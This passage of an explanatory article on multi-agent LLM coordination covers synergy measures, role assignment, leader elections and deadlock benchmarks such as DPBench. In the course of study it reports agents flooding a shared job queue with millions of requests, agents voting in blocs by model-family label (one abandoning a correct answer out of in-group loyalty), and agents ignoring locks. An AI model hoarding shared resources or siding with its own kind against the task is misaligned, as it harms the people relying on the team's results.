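Riedl's main aim was to detect coordination from the record of guesses, whether or not a group won. The method, information decomposition, asks how several sources together predict a target. Suppose an observer wants to predict the group's next error from two agents' current guesses:

- The information is redundant if either guess alone provides it, as when both agents always move together.
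- It is unique if only one particular agent's guess provides it.
- It is synergistic if the observer needs both guesses.

A lamp with two switches is a pure case of synergy. Each switch is on or off at random, and the lamp lights when exactly one is on. An observer who sees only one switch can do no better than guess whether the lamp is lit, while an observer who sees both can work it out with certainty.

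The formulas use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For two sources X₁ and X₂,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

The data give the three left-hand sides, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the unknowns separately, and a common choice sets Red to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

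The choice of definition affects the amount of synergy. Suppose the lamp lights only when both switches are on. Each switch alone gives 0.311 bits about the lamp, and the two together give 0.811. The common definition then gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits and a synergy of 0.5 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the same case with a definition based on what one can reveal about the lamp without giving away either switch, and gets a synergy of 0.311 bits.

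Riedl applied the method in two main ways. One test takes pairs of agents and measures the synergy in how their current guesses predict their next guesses. The other looks at the whole group:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, and Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the hidden number. A positive S means that the current error predicts the next one better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. A negative S is inconclusive, because the sum can subtract redundant information once for every agent. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled records, in which any real coordination should disappear.

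The pair test found significant synergy in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of groups whose agents had personas and also thought about the other agents. But that last condition was the only one in which three agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error. A third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so Riedl attributes this predictability to agents aligning with the shared feedback. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often.

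Some of this evidence is fragile. In the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, although tests that pooled the groups were strongly positive. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, the pair test showed synergy in the third condition against one baseline (p = 0.025) but not against another (p = 0.991).

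Synergy can also be zero in a well-coordinated group. Suppose the agents divide their roles perfectly, with one adjusting its guess and nine holding theirs. The nine constant guesses carry no information, so anything the guesses predict is unique to the agent that adjusts. Conversely, the plain groups had plenty of synergy over time but little alignment between agents. The method can show that agents' behaviour is interdependent, but researchers have to examine the results separately to find out whether this helps.

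Riedl and Rosas nevertheless want to make synergy the test for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would at least make such claims refutable. They accept that researchers must still choose what counts as a part, which target to predict, how far ahead to look and which definition of redundancy to use. They also warn that finding synergy in observed behaviour doesn't establish what caused it, and advise researchers to report a second measure that could give a conflicting result.

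A more basic difficulty comes from mathematics. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can keep three ordinary properties of information at once:

- No component is ever negative.
- Relabelling the possible values changes nothing.
- Information about a target with two parts equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known.

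The proof is about the method in general, not AI agents. It means that every measure of synergy lacks some property people would normally expect of information, though this doesn't make synergy meaningless. A finding of synergy is more convincing when it holds under more than one measure.

### The flooded job queue

Over-correction can also exhaust a shared resource. In one experiment in Anthropic's study of multiagent problems, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

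A single agent that wants its job to get through has good reason to ask more often. When all the agents do this, they create the congestion they are reacting to. In the simplified model, this is worse than too large a g. The agents respond to an overload by adding to it, so g is negative and the overload grows without ever changing direction.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols. Whether this works depends on the agents' instructions, their motivations and how readily the AI model collaborates. The simplified model helps compare some protocols the agents might adopt.

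With staggered updates, only one agent adjusts at a time. If each agent corrects a fraction g of the error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − g, regardless of the size of the group. A single agent can therefore safely correct the whole error if its range allows. But the agents need an order of turns, which identical agents can't produce without some label or random draw. In a large group, an agent may also wait a long time for its turn.

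Back-off means waiting longer after each refusal, for example twice as long each time. An agent that starts at 30 requests a second would wait about 34 seconds after ten refusals. Like halving g, this reduces the load without anyone knowing how many agents there are. The waits need a random part, or agents that fail together will retry together. Back-off also relies on every agent following it, since an agent that keeps asking 30 times a second will get most of the places the others give up.

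A quota limits how many requests the system accepts from each agent, so it works even if the agents never learn to limit their own requests. But someone has to set the quota, and dividing the capacity equally again requires knowing n. Fixed quotas also waste capacity when some agents have nothing to submit while others have long queues.

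## Ways of assigning roles

A quota gives every agent the same share of a resource. A team also has to decide which agent takes which part of the task, because the parts usually differ and some agents may be better at some parts than others.

Suppose agents A and B have two tasks to do, and each takes exactly one. Their costs in minutes are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 |
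| Agent B | 2 | 9 |

An obvious method, assigning the fastest agent-task pair first, gives task 1 to A, which takes 1 minute, and leaves B with task 2, which takes 9, for a total of 10 minutes. The best assignment gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B. Each takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. A is faster at both tasks, but doing task 2 instead of task 1 takes A only 1 minute longer, while it would take B 7 minutes longer. If B needed 1,000 minutes for task 2, assigning the fastest pair first would take a total of 1,001 minutes, and the best assignment would still take 4.

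The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the assignment of n tasks to n agents that minimizes a total, such as travel time. It does so without trying every possible assignment, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten agents and ten tasks. Modern versions take a number of steps proportional to n³.

Getting the table of costs is harder, because language-model agents can estimate only roughly what a task will cost them. The method also assumes that the costs can be added together, but in a multi-variable task the cost of one part often depends on how another agent did its part. The procedures researchers have proposed differ mostly in who supplies this information and who decides.

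### A lead agent

A lead agent divides the task into subtasks and assigns each one to an agent, based on some description of the other agents. *AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) also has the lead monitor the work and reconcile results that don't fit together.

AdaptOrch also has a rule for deciding when a team needs a lead. A language model first lists the subtasks and rates each dependency between them from 0 (none) to 1 (critical). If there are no dependencies, all the subtasks run at once. If the subtasks form a single chain, they run one after another. Otherwise, the team gets a lead when there are more than five subtasks and the average rating is above 0.6. In all other cases, the subtasks run in parallel or in stages.

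This rule works only if the model identifies the dependencies at the start. If it misses one, two connected subtasks may go to agents that never see each other's work.

A lead that knew all four costs in the example could find the assignment that costs 4. In practice it has to guess them, and a wrong guess affects every agent. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in COHERENT, a system in which one language model chooses every robot's actions. The model misjudged how far the team had got, and all the robots stood idle while an object was still missing. Local details, such as a blocked path or a failed grasp, can also be missing from the lead's summary or out of date by the time it decides.

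### Announcing tasks and collecting bids

In Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol, published in 1980, the agents that would do the work make the estimates. An agent with a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, specifies which agents are eligible and what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline. Free agents compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which later reports the result.

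The winner can split its task and announce the pieces, so one agent can be a manager and a contractor at the same time. Smith's example was a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which sensors exist or where they are, because the bids contain this information.

In the two-task example, the result depends on the order of the announcements. If the manager announces task 1 first, A wins it with a bid of 1, B has to take task 2, and the total is 10. If the manager announces task 2 first, A wins it with a bid of 2, B takes task 1, and the total is 4. A manager that announced both tasks and waited for all four bids could find the best assignment. But when several managers announce tasks independently, none of them sees all the bids.

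The protocol stalls if nobody bids, either because every agent is busy or because the manager set the conditions too strictly. The manager then has to announce the task again, perhaps on easier terms. The protocol also relies on honest and accurate bids. Copies of one language model with the same information tend to make the same bid, so the manager needs a way to break ties.

### Auctions without a centre

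The consensus-based bundle algorithm assigns tasks without a manager. Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published it in 2009 for teams of robots and unmanned aircraft. Each agent records the highest bid it knows of for each task and which agent made it. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each agent builds a bundle by adding one task at a time. It picks the task that would add the most value, skipping any task on which another agent has already bid more.

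In the second phase, agents exchange lists with their neighbours. An agent that learns of a higher bid gives up that task, along with every task it added to its bundle afterwards. Suppose a drone planned to photograph a farm and then added a bridge because it was on the way home. If it loses the farm, its estimate for the bridge is wrong, so it has to reconsider both.

The agents repeat the two phases until nothing changes. If the network is connected and no task gains value as an agent's bundle grows, they always reach an assignment in which no two agents hold the same task. If their information is accurate, this assignment has at least half the value of the best one.

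An assignment with half the best possible value can still be a poor one. Suppose that in the example a task's value to an agent is 10 minus the agent's cost, and each bundle holds one task. A bids 9 for task 1 and B bids 8. After they exchange lists, B gives up task 1 and takes task 2, which is worth 1 to it. The total value is 10 out of a possible 16, which satisfies the guarantee, but the total cost is again 10 instead of 4.

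Dimitri Bertsekas's older auction algorithm does better here because agents bid according to how much they would lose by taking their second choice. A would lose 1 by taking task 2 instead of task 1, and B would lose 7. B therefore outbids A for task 1, A takes task 2, and the cost is 4.

The condition about growing bundles is a problem for multi-variable tasks. An agent that has written the code for sending data already knows the format, so it can write the receiving code more easily than another agent could. The second task becomes more valuable to that agent once it has the first, so the guarantee no longer applies. The basic algorithm also assumes that each task needs one agent, so it can't assign two agents to lift a piano.

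### Choosing in turn or all at once

Agents can also choose their own roles. If they choose in turn, the order matters. In the example, whichever agent goes first takes task 1, so the total is 10 if A goes first and 4 if B does. If both choose at the same moment, both take task 1 and nobody does task 2.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared these procedures on written business tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The tests gave agents one of four main protocols. In a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini on the harder tasks, the scores were:

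| Protocol | What an agent knows when it settles its role | Calls to the model for N agents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | The role and phase the lead gave it | N + 1 | 0.640 |
| Fixed order | The finished work of every earlier agent | N, one after another | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | The roles the others say they will take | 2N | 0.510 |
| Simultaneous choice | Who took which role in earlier tasks | N | 0.503 |

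In the fixed order, each agent could pick any role or skip the task. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the sum of these ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

Dochkina then compared the two best protocols on larger teams, with 16 agents and 120 tasks per model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 and the lead agent 0.767, a gap of about 1.7 rating points out of 16. The gap was similar with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). The other two protocols have only the pilot scores.

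Simultaneous choice did badly because agents duplicated each other's roles. They could all read the same record of earlier tasks, but it didn't include who was taking which role in the current one.

Announcing intentions hardly helped, for a less obvious reason. Suppose three of the eight agents announce that they will cover security. All three see the clash and decide again at the same moment. If they reason alike, they may all stay with security or all move to costs. A fixed order puts the agents in different situations, so the second agent finds a completed security analysis and has little reason to write another.

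Finished work also contains more information than a stated intention. An agent that announces "I will cover security" hasn't told the others which deadline its analysis will assume or whether it will include suppliers. An agent that reads the completed analysis can use the same deadline, fill in what is missing and correct mistakes. And as Dochkina points out, an intention can still change after others have read it.

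A fixed order is slower than working in parallel. If each of 16 agents needs a minute, a fixed order takes 16 minutes, while a team whose lead plans for a minute and then sets everyone to work at once takes about two. Dochkina suggests working in batches, where each batch reads everything the previous ones finished. This would save time, but agents within a batch could again duplicate each other's work.

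The comparison with the lead agent changes two things at once. Agents under the lead had assigned roles and also worked in parallel, so they couldn't read each other's output. A lead that assigned roles to agents working in turn might have scored just as well, but none of the four protocols tests this. The results are therefore stronger evidence for letting agents read finished work than for letting them choose their own roles.

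There are other reasons for caution. Language models did all the scoring, and they may prefer longer answers. The tasks were synthetic and the output was text, so duplicated work lowered the quality but didn't break anything, whereas a duplicated change to a program might break it. One author designed the protocols and ran the comparisons, so an independent replication would be very valuable.

Free choice of roles may also suit only some models. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles freely and 0.574 with fixed roles. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need a rigid structure. But in the 16-agent comparison, where agents also chose their own roles, GLM-5 gained about as much from the fixed order as the other models did. Perhaps a weaker model can choose a sensible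 role only when it can see what others have finished.

### Electing a leader

A team with no lead agent can elect one. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Aegean, a protocol for groups of language models that uses an election like those in ordinary computer networks. The protocol divides time into numbered terms. An agent that wants to lead moves to a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. An agent that receives a request with a higher term number than its own moves to that term and votes for the sender. Each agent has one vote per term, and a candidate wins when it has votes from a majority of the agents.

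No term can have two leaders. With five agents, a quorum is three, so two winners would need six votes. But a term can have no leader, for example if the votes split two, two and one. If that happens, or if the leader stops responding, the agents wait for a set time and try again in the next term. Identical agents could keep splitting the vote by starting new elections at the same moment. Raft, a widely used protocol that Aegean's election resembles, avoids this by making each computer wait for a random time.

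Aegean's voters don't compare the candidates, which is reasonable because the leader needs no special skill. Every agent works on the same question, so the leader never divides the work. It only collects the answers and sends them round for everyone to improve. The protocol's correctness proof assumes that agents fail only by stopping. An agent that voted twice could give a term two leaders, so handling the votes with ordinary software is safer than leaving them to a language model.

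The robots in DynaHMRC vote on merit. The teams combine up to four types: a fixed arm, an arm on wheels, a wheeled robot with no arm, and a drone. Their tasks include finding objects around a simulated home and packing them in a tray. Each robot runs its own language model, and the election goes as follows:

1. Each robot describes what it can do.
2. Each proposes a division of the work and gives a short campaign speech.
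3. Each votes for one robot, and the robot with the most votes becomes leader.
4. If there is a tie for first place, the robots see the vote counts and vote again.
5. If three rounds produce no leader, a separate language model acts as referee and picks one.

The leader's plan then guides the whole team, but each robot still chooses its own actions. About 80% of elections produced a leader in the first round, and fewer than 4% needed the referee. The robots usually elected the arm on wheels if the team had one, a sensible choice because it can both fetch and handle objects.

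With a small model that Yu and colleagues had trained for these tasks, removing the leader reduced the success rate from 85% to 72% when the task stayed the same, and from 80% to 60% when its goal changed partway through.

Who led seems to have mattered much less. Yu and colleagues replaced half the votes with random ones in the packing task. When the goal stayed the same, success fell from 83% to 78% in teams with two types of robot and from 71% to 70% in teams with three, and stayed at 100% in teams with four. These differences are small for experiments with a few dozen runs at most. The usual favourite may often have won anyway, since half the votes were still genuine. But the results would also make sense if elections help mainly by getting everyone to follow the same plan, even if it isn't the best one.

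### Voting in blocs

Elections can go wrong when voters have something irrelevant to organise around. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents from several model families, such as Qwen and Gemma, elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. A candidate needed at least 75% of the votes, and the group failed if nobody reached this within 20 rounds. No agent gained from having a particular leader.

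In some groups, the agents could see which family each of them belonged to:

| Agents | Success without labels | Success with labels | Rounds without labels | Rounds with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |

When agents could see the labels, they tended to side with others from their own family. In a group of 12 with three agents from each of four families, a candidate needs nine votes, so if each family votes together, three families have to agree. Groups of 12 also generated about 80% more text when the labels were visible.

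When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the model family names, agents formed blocs with others given the same name, and their real families made little difference. One Qwen model labelled Gpt wrote, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also produced blocs.

Bloc voting can also lead a group to a wrong answer. In another test, groups answered difficult science questions by electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. One Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, partly because it considered Qwen models reliable. A round later it adopted the wrong answer, and the group then elected the agent it had backed. Across all the questions, labels lowered the success rate from 82% to 75% in groups of nine.

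Del Giudice and colleagues describe the election as a game without stakes, but they told agents in the prompt that the leader would speak to humans for the group and relay the humans' orders. Some agents may have wanted one of their own in charge for this reason. It can't be the whole explanation, since blocs also formed in the science test, which had no such instruction.

Labels made coordination possible in DivvyBench because each one belonged to a single agent and identified the share of the targets it should take. In the elections, by contrast, several agents shared each family name, which gave no indication of who should lead. The agents also had unique numbers, and a convention that the lowest number leads would have settled every election in one round. Nobody had given them such a rule, so they needed about seven rounds even without family names. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend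 hiding family names from the agents and keeping them in the software that manages the team.

### What a role has to specify

Each of these procedures can give every agent a title without making clear who does what. In Dochkina's experiments, eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over many tasks. That doesn't show that they divided the work well, since a "security strategist" and a "risk architect" could easily write the same analysis.

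A title can also leave unclear who makes a decision that affects several agents. In a software team, the title "backend developer" doesn't specify who chooses the format in which the app and its server exchange data. Two agents given only titles might each choose a format, or each wait for the other to choose. An instruction such as "You own the server's files and decide the data format, and the app's developer reads the format from this file" assigns the decision to one agent.

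A role must also specify when responsibility passes from one agent to another. Yu and colleagues saw a wheeled arm put an object within reach of a fixed arm, then pick it up again just as the fixed arm was trying to grasp it. The wheeled arm's role was to transport objects, but nothing specified that its responsibility for an object ended once it had put the object down.

More precise roles can cause a different problem if agents follow them too strictly. In other runs, the arm on wheels had nothing to carry and could have helped the wheeled robot search, but it waited for that robot to finish because searching was not its job. A better role would have told the arm to join the search whenever it had nothing to transport.

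## Sharing resources without deadlock

Agents with clear roles may still need the same resources. Suppose one agent runs the tests, another maintains the database, and both need the test server and the database file for a few minutes. If the first takes the server and waits for the file, while the second takes the file and waits for the server, neither can continue.

### Five philosophers and five forks

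The standard example of deadlock is the dining philosophers, a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who analysed it in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). Five philosophers at a table alternate between thinking and eating, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. DPBench takes its table and forks from this puzzle.

Number the philosophers and the forks from 0 to 4. Philosopher 0 has fork 0 on the left and fork 1 on the right, and so on round to philosopher 4, who has fork 4 on the left and fork 0 on the right. All five follow the same program: take the left fork, take the right fork, eat, put both back. If they all get hungry at once, the following happens:

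1. Each philosopher takes the left fork, so all five forks are in use.
2. Each reaches for the right fork, which a neighbour is holding.
3. Each waits for that neighbour to finish eating, but nobody can start.

The program works for one philosopher and usually for five. It fails only with unlucky timing, so ordinary testing can easily miss the problem.

### Four conditions and a fixed order

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks* (1971), list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

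- Only one agent at a time can use each resource (mutual exclusion).
- Agents keep what they have while waiting for more (hold and wait).
- Nobody can take a resource away from an agent that is still using it (no preemption).
- There is a circle of agents in which each holds something the next one wants (circular wait).

Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. The first often can't be removed, since two agents can't safely edit the same file at the same time. Coffman and colleagues describe a way to remove each of the others. Agents can request everything they need at once, although some of it may then sit unused for a long time. They can release everything they hold whenever a request fails, which is practical only if they can save their work and resume it later. Or they can all take resources in the same fixed order.

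With a fixed order, each philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first. This changes the behaviour of philosopher 4 only:

| Philosopher | Left fork first | Lower number first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holds 0, waits for 1 | Holds 0, waits for 1 |
| 1 | Holds 1, waits for 2 | Holds 1, waits for 2 |
| 2 | Holds 2, waits for 3 | Holds 2, waits for 3 |
| 3 | Holds 3, waits for 4 | Holds 3, takes 4 and eats |
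| 4 | Holds 4, waits for 0 | Holds nothing, waits for 0 |

When philosopher 3 finishes, philosopher 2 can take fork 3 and eat, then philosopher 1, and so on.

The same argument works for any number of agents and resources. An agent that follows the order waits only for resources with higher numbers than any it holds. If agents were waiting in a circle, the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to where they started, which is impossible.

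The order has to be global, so that every agent ranks the forks the same way. "Right fork first" can deadlock just as "left fork first" can, because each agent starts with a different fork. In one DPBench episode, three copies of GPT-5.2 made this error. One reasoned, "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first." The other two did the same, and the group deadlocked.

Language models can get this right when they design the whole system. In *TraceFix* (2026), a model asked to write a protocol for seven philosophers produced a correct ordering on its first attempt, and a program that checks every reachable state (about 867,000 of them) could verify it. By contrast, the three GPT-5.2 agents each had to choose a rule alone and could see only their own two forks.

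Another remedy, suggested by a course page from Indiana University, is to let only four of the five philosophers compete for the forks at a time, so that at least one can always get two. In *On the advantages of free choice* (1981), Lehmann and Rabin prove that identical philosophers with no central helper can't be guaranteed to avoid deadlock if their program is deterministic. If they can make random choices, a program exists that lets every hungry philosopher eat with probability 1.

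### Locks, leases and queues

A lock is a record that one agent has exclusive use of a resource. Everyone else has to wait until the holder releases it.

Language-model agents don't always handle locks well. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Agents of equal standing claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same one. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors by refusing any change from an agent that doesn't hold the lock, and by releasing the lock as soon as the change is complete.

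A lease is a lock that expires after a set time, so an agent that crashes can't block the others forever. This removes the third condition, because the software can take the resource back. Choosing the time limit is difficult. An agent may reason for several minutes between actions, and if its lease runs out meanwhile, it may go on writing after another agent has started. To prevent this, the software can give each lease a higher number than the last and reject writes that carry an old number. Someone still has to clean up any work the first agent left half finished.

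A queue serves agents in the order they asked, which guarantees each one a turn at a single resource as long as every holder eventually finishes. But it doesn't prevent deadlock when agents need several resources. Each of the five philosophers could be first in the queue for their second fork and still wait forever.

### Endless yielding and starvation

Agents can also fail to make progress without being deadlocked. Suppose each philosopher puts the left fork back if the right one is taken, waits a minute and tries again. If all five act at the same time, they keep picking up their left forks and putting them down, and nobody ever eats. Computer scientists call this livelock. Random waiting times usually end it, as they do with repeated requests to a job queue.

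Trying to keep every agent up to date can cause livelock too. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one agent that must set x to half of y and another that must set y to half of x. The software notifies each agent whenever the other changes its number. Each change makes the other's work outdated, so both keep recalculating and never finish. Ranking the agents solves this. The first agent sets its number once and ignores the second's changes, and the second adjusts to the first and stops.

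In starvation, unlike deadlock, the group makes progress but some agent never gets its turn. Dijkstra's own solution to the puzzle lets a philosopher eat whenever neither neighbour is eating. This prevents deadlock, but a philosopher can still starve if the neighbours' meals overlap so that at least one of them is always eating. Dijkstra suggested adding a "very hungry" state that gives priority to a philosopher who has waited too long.

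Systems without locks can also starve agents. Under optimistic concurrency control, agents read freely, but the software rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent read it, and the agent has to try again. In *S-Bus* (2026), 85.6% of attempts failed when 16 agents shared one item. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding within K tries is 1 − 0.856ᴷ, which is only about 54% for the default limit of five tries. An agent needs about 19 tries to reach 95%. In practice, conflicts tend to come in bursts, which makes long runs of failures more likely.

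### What DPBench measured

Hasan and BusiReddyGari published DPBench in February 2026 and extended it in June. The benchmark's agents are always hungry, and if two reach for the same fork at once, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An episode ends in deadlock when every agent holds exactly one fork.

The main test had five agents and no messages. Each model ran 20 or 30 episodes in each mode, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

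| Agents | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, acting simultaneously | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

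When acting simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than random agents did, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps heavily with the random agents' interval. Random agents have an advantage on this measure because they keep putting forks down for no reason. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still ate more than the random agents, at about 0.45 meals per step compared with 0.30, but Llama (0.27) and Gemini (0.15) ate less.

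DPBench may also overstate how stuck the agents were. They could release a fork at any time, so a group in which everyone holds one fork could still recover if an agent released its fork, but the episode ends before that can happen.

Taking turns doesn't by itself prevent deadlock. If four agents have each taken their left fork, the fifth will see that its right fork is gone and its left one is free. If it takes the left one, the group deadlocks. It should wait so that a neighbour can take that fork and eat.

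But Claude and Grok waited too much. When taking turns, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with about 11% for Gemini. With five agents sharing 30 steps, each gets only about six turns, and a few unnecessary waits can use up most of them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count running out of steps this way as a deadlock, so Claude's 60% deadlock rate includes groups whose agents were yielding to each other rather than blocked. The count is hard to interpret, because random agents taking turns averaged only about 1.4 meals in 30 steps but had no recorded deadlocks.

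### Does the protocol or the model decide?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model, determines whether agents coordinate. Their best evidence comes from changing the conditions for five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents acting simultaneously:

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70–95) | 0.14 |
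| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
| Rule for even and odd numbers | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Prompt without the goals | 20 | 100% (84–100) | 0.00 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. A result of 0 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%, so the table can't show which of the successful changes is the most reliable. Giving agents a memory of the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

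The prompt that asked agents to predict their neighbours' actions also told them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at the same time, so its results don't show that prediction alone would have worked.

The rule in the seventh row, a short paragraph, has even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left. Agents 0 and 1 therefore both start with the fork between them, and only one can get it. The other holds nothing, so the five agents can't each hold a fork at the same time.

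But this rule almost certainly starved two of the five agents. If contested forks go to the lower-numbered agent, a hand calculation gives agents 0 to 4 6, 0, 10, 0 and 6 meals respectively in 30 steps. Agent 1 loses every contest to agent 0, and agent 3 loses every one to agent 2. These totals match the published meal rate of 0.733 and fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means equal shares. Neither figure varied between episodes. The rule eliminated deadlock and produced the most meals, but a team that needed work from all five agents would have failed.

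*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), another test based on the same puzzle, shows the opposite problem. Its scoring formula gives one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so a group in which nobody eats can score 1.0 if it avoids deadlock and idling penalties. Low deadlock rates are good evidence of coordination only if the agents also get their work done.

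The results support the claim that the protocol matters a great deal, but they don't show that the model is unimportant. Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three models but not for Claude or Grok. A single round of messages barely changed Gemini's rate but raised GPT-5.2's from 25% to 65%. The prompt changes and longer discussions were tested only on Gemini, which had the highest initial rate, so nobody knows how much they would help the other models.

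The effect of group size is also hard to interpret. With ten agents, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%, but the rate for random play also fell, from 13.3% to zero. A deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side. If each agent picks a side by tossing a coin, five agents all pick the same side one time in 16, and ten do so one time in 512. Deadlock therefore becomes rarer in larger groups even if the agents coordinate no better. Several agents in a group of ten could also go hungry without the group counting as deadlocked.

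All five models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari released DPBench as a package that anyone can run on a new model, but no one seems to have published an independent replication yet. Newer models might well avoid these deadlocks, especially since the puzzle is famous. A disguised version with different resources would be a more informative test.

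### Files, calendars and computing jobs

Forks are unusually simple resources. Each agent knows from the start which two it needs, and it can put them down without losing anything. An agent repairing software may have to read much of the code before it knows which files to change, so it can't decide in advance to take them in a fixed order.

Lyu and colleagues tested locks and other methods on ten office and server-maintenance tasks, each paired with a second task designed to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times with each method. With locks, agents started by reading widely and took shared read locks on everything they read. Each then needed to change something the other had read, and neither would release its lock. Trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked one after the other. Optimistic control was slower than working in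 sequence, because agents had to redo minutes of reasoning after a conflict. With no coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. These failure rates would be lower on ordinary tasks, which conflict less often.

Locking only the things that agents change isn't enough either. In one of these pairs, agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software, while agent B made a test copy of one service. A listed the services, and B then copied one that A hadn't yet repaired. They never changed the same object, and both reported success, but the new copy still had the fault.

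CoAgent ranks the agents instead of the resources. When an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, the software notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether any of its work needs fixing. Since notifications only go from higher to lower priority, they cannot form a circle. The agents finished 1.4 times as fast as when they worked one after another, and about 95% of trials ended correctly. In the rest, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

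The method also relies on every tool declaring what it reads and changes, and on undoing changes made in the wrong order. Emails and payments can't be undone, so the software delays them until all higher-priority agents have finished.

Calendars are closer to the fork problem. Suppose two agents are each booking a meeting with Anna and Ben at three o'clock on Friday. If one reserves Anna's time and the other reserves Ben's, each can end up waiting for the other. Reserving people in alphabetical order would prevent this, and tentative reservations should expire in case an agent abandons the booking. But if the meeting time is flexible, an agent might do better to release its reservations and try another slot.

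Computing jobs often need several identical units, such as graphics processors. If a machine has four processors and two jobs need three each, the jobs deadlock when each takes two and waits for a third. Numbering the kinds of resource doesn't prevent this unless each job also has to request all its processors at once. Another option is to limit how many jobs start, which is the same idea as keeping one philosopher away from the table. *HiveMind* (2026) proposes such limits for coding agents that compete for calls to a model, because an agent whose call fails midway often can't recover its work.

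Agents can also deadlock while waiting for replies. If A waits for an answer from B, B waits for C and C waits for A, all three are stuck, even though no resource is locked. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by letting a new question wake a waiting agent and cancel its wait. When C asks A, A stops waiting for B and can answer.

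## Acting at the right moment

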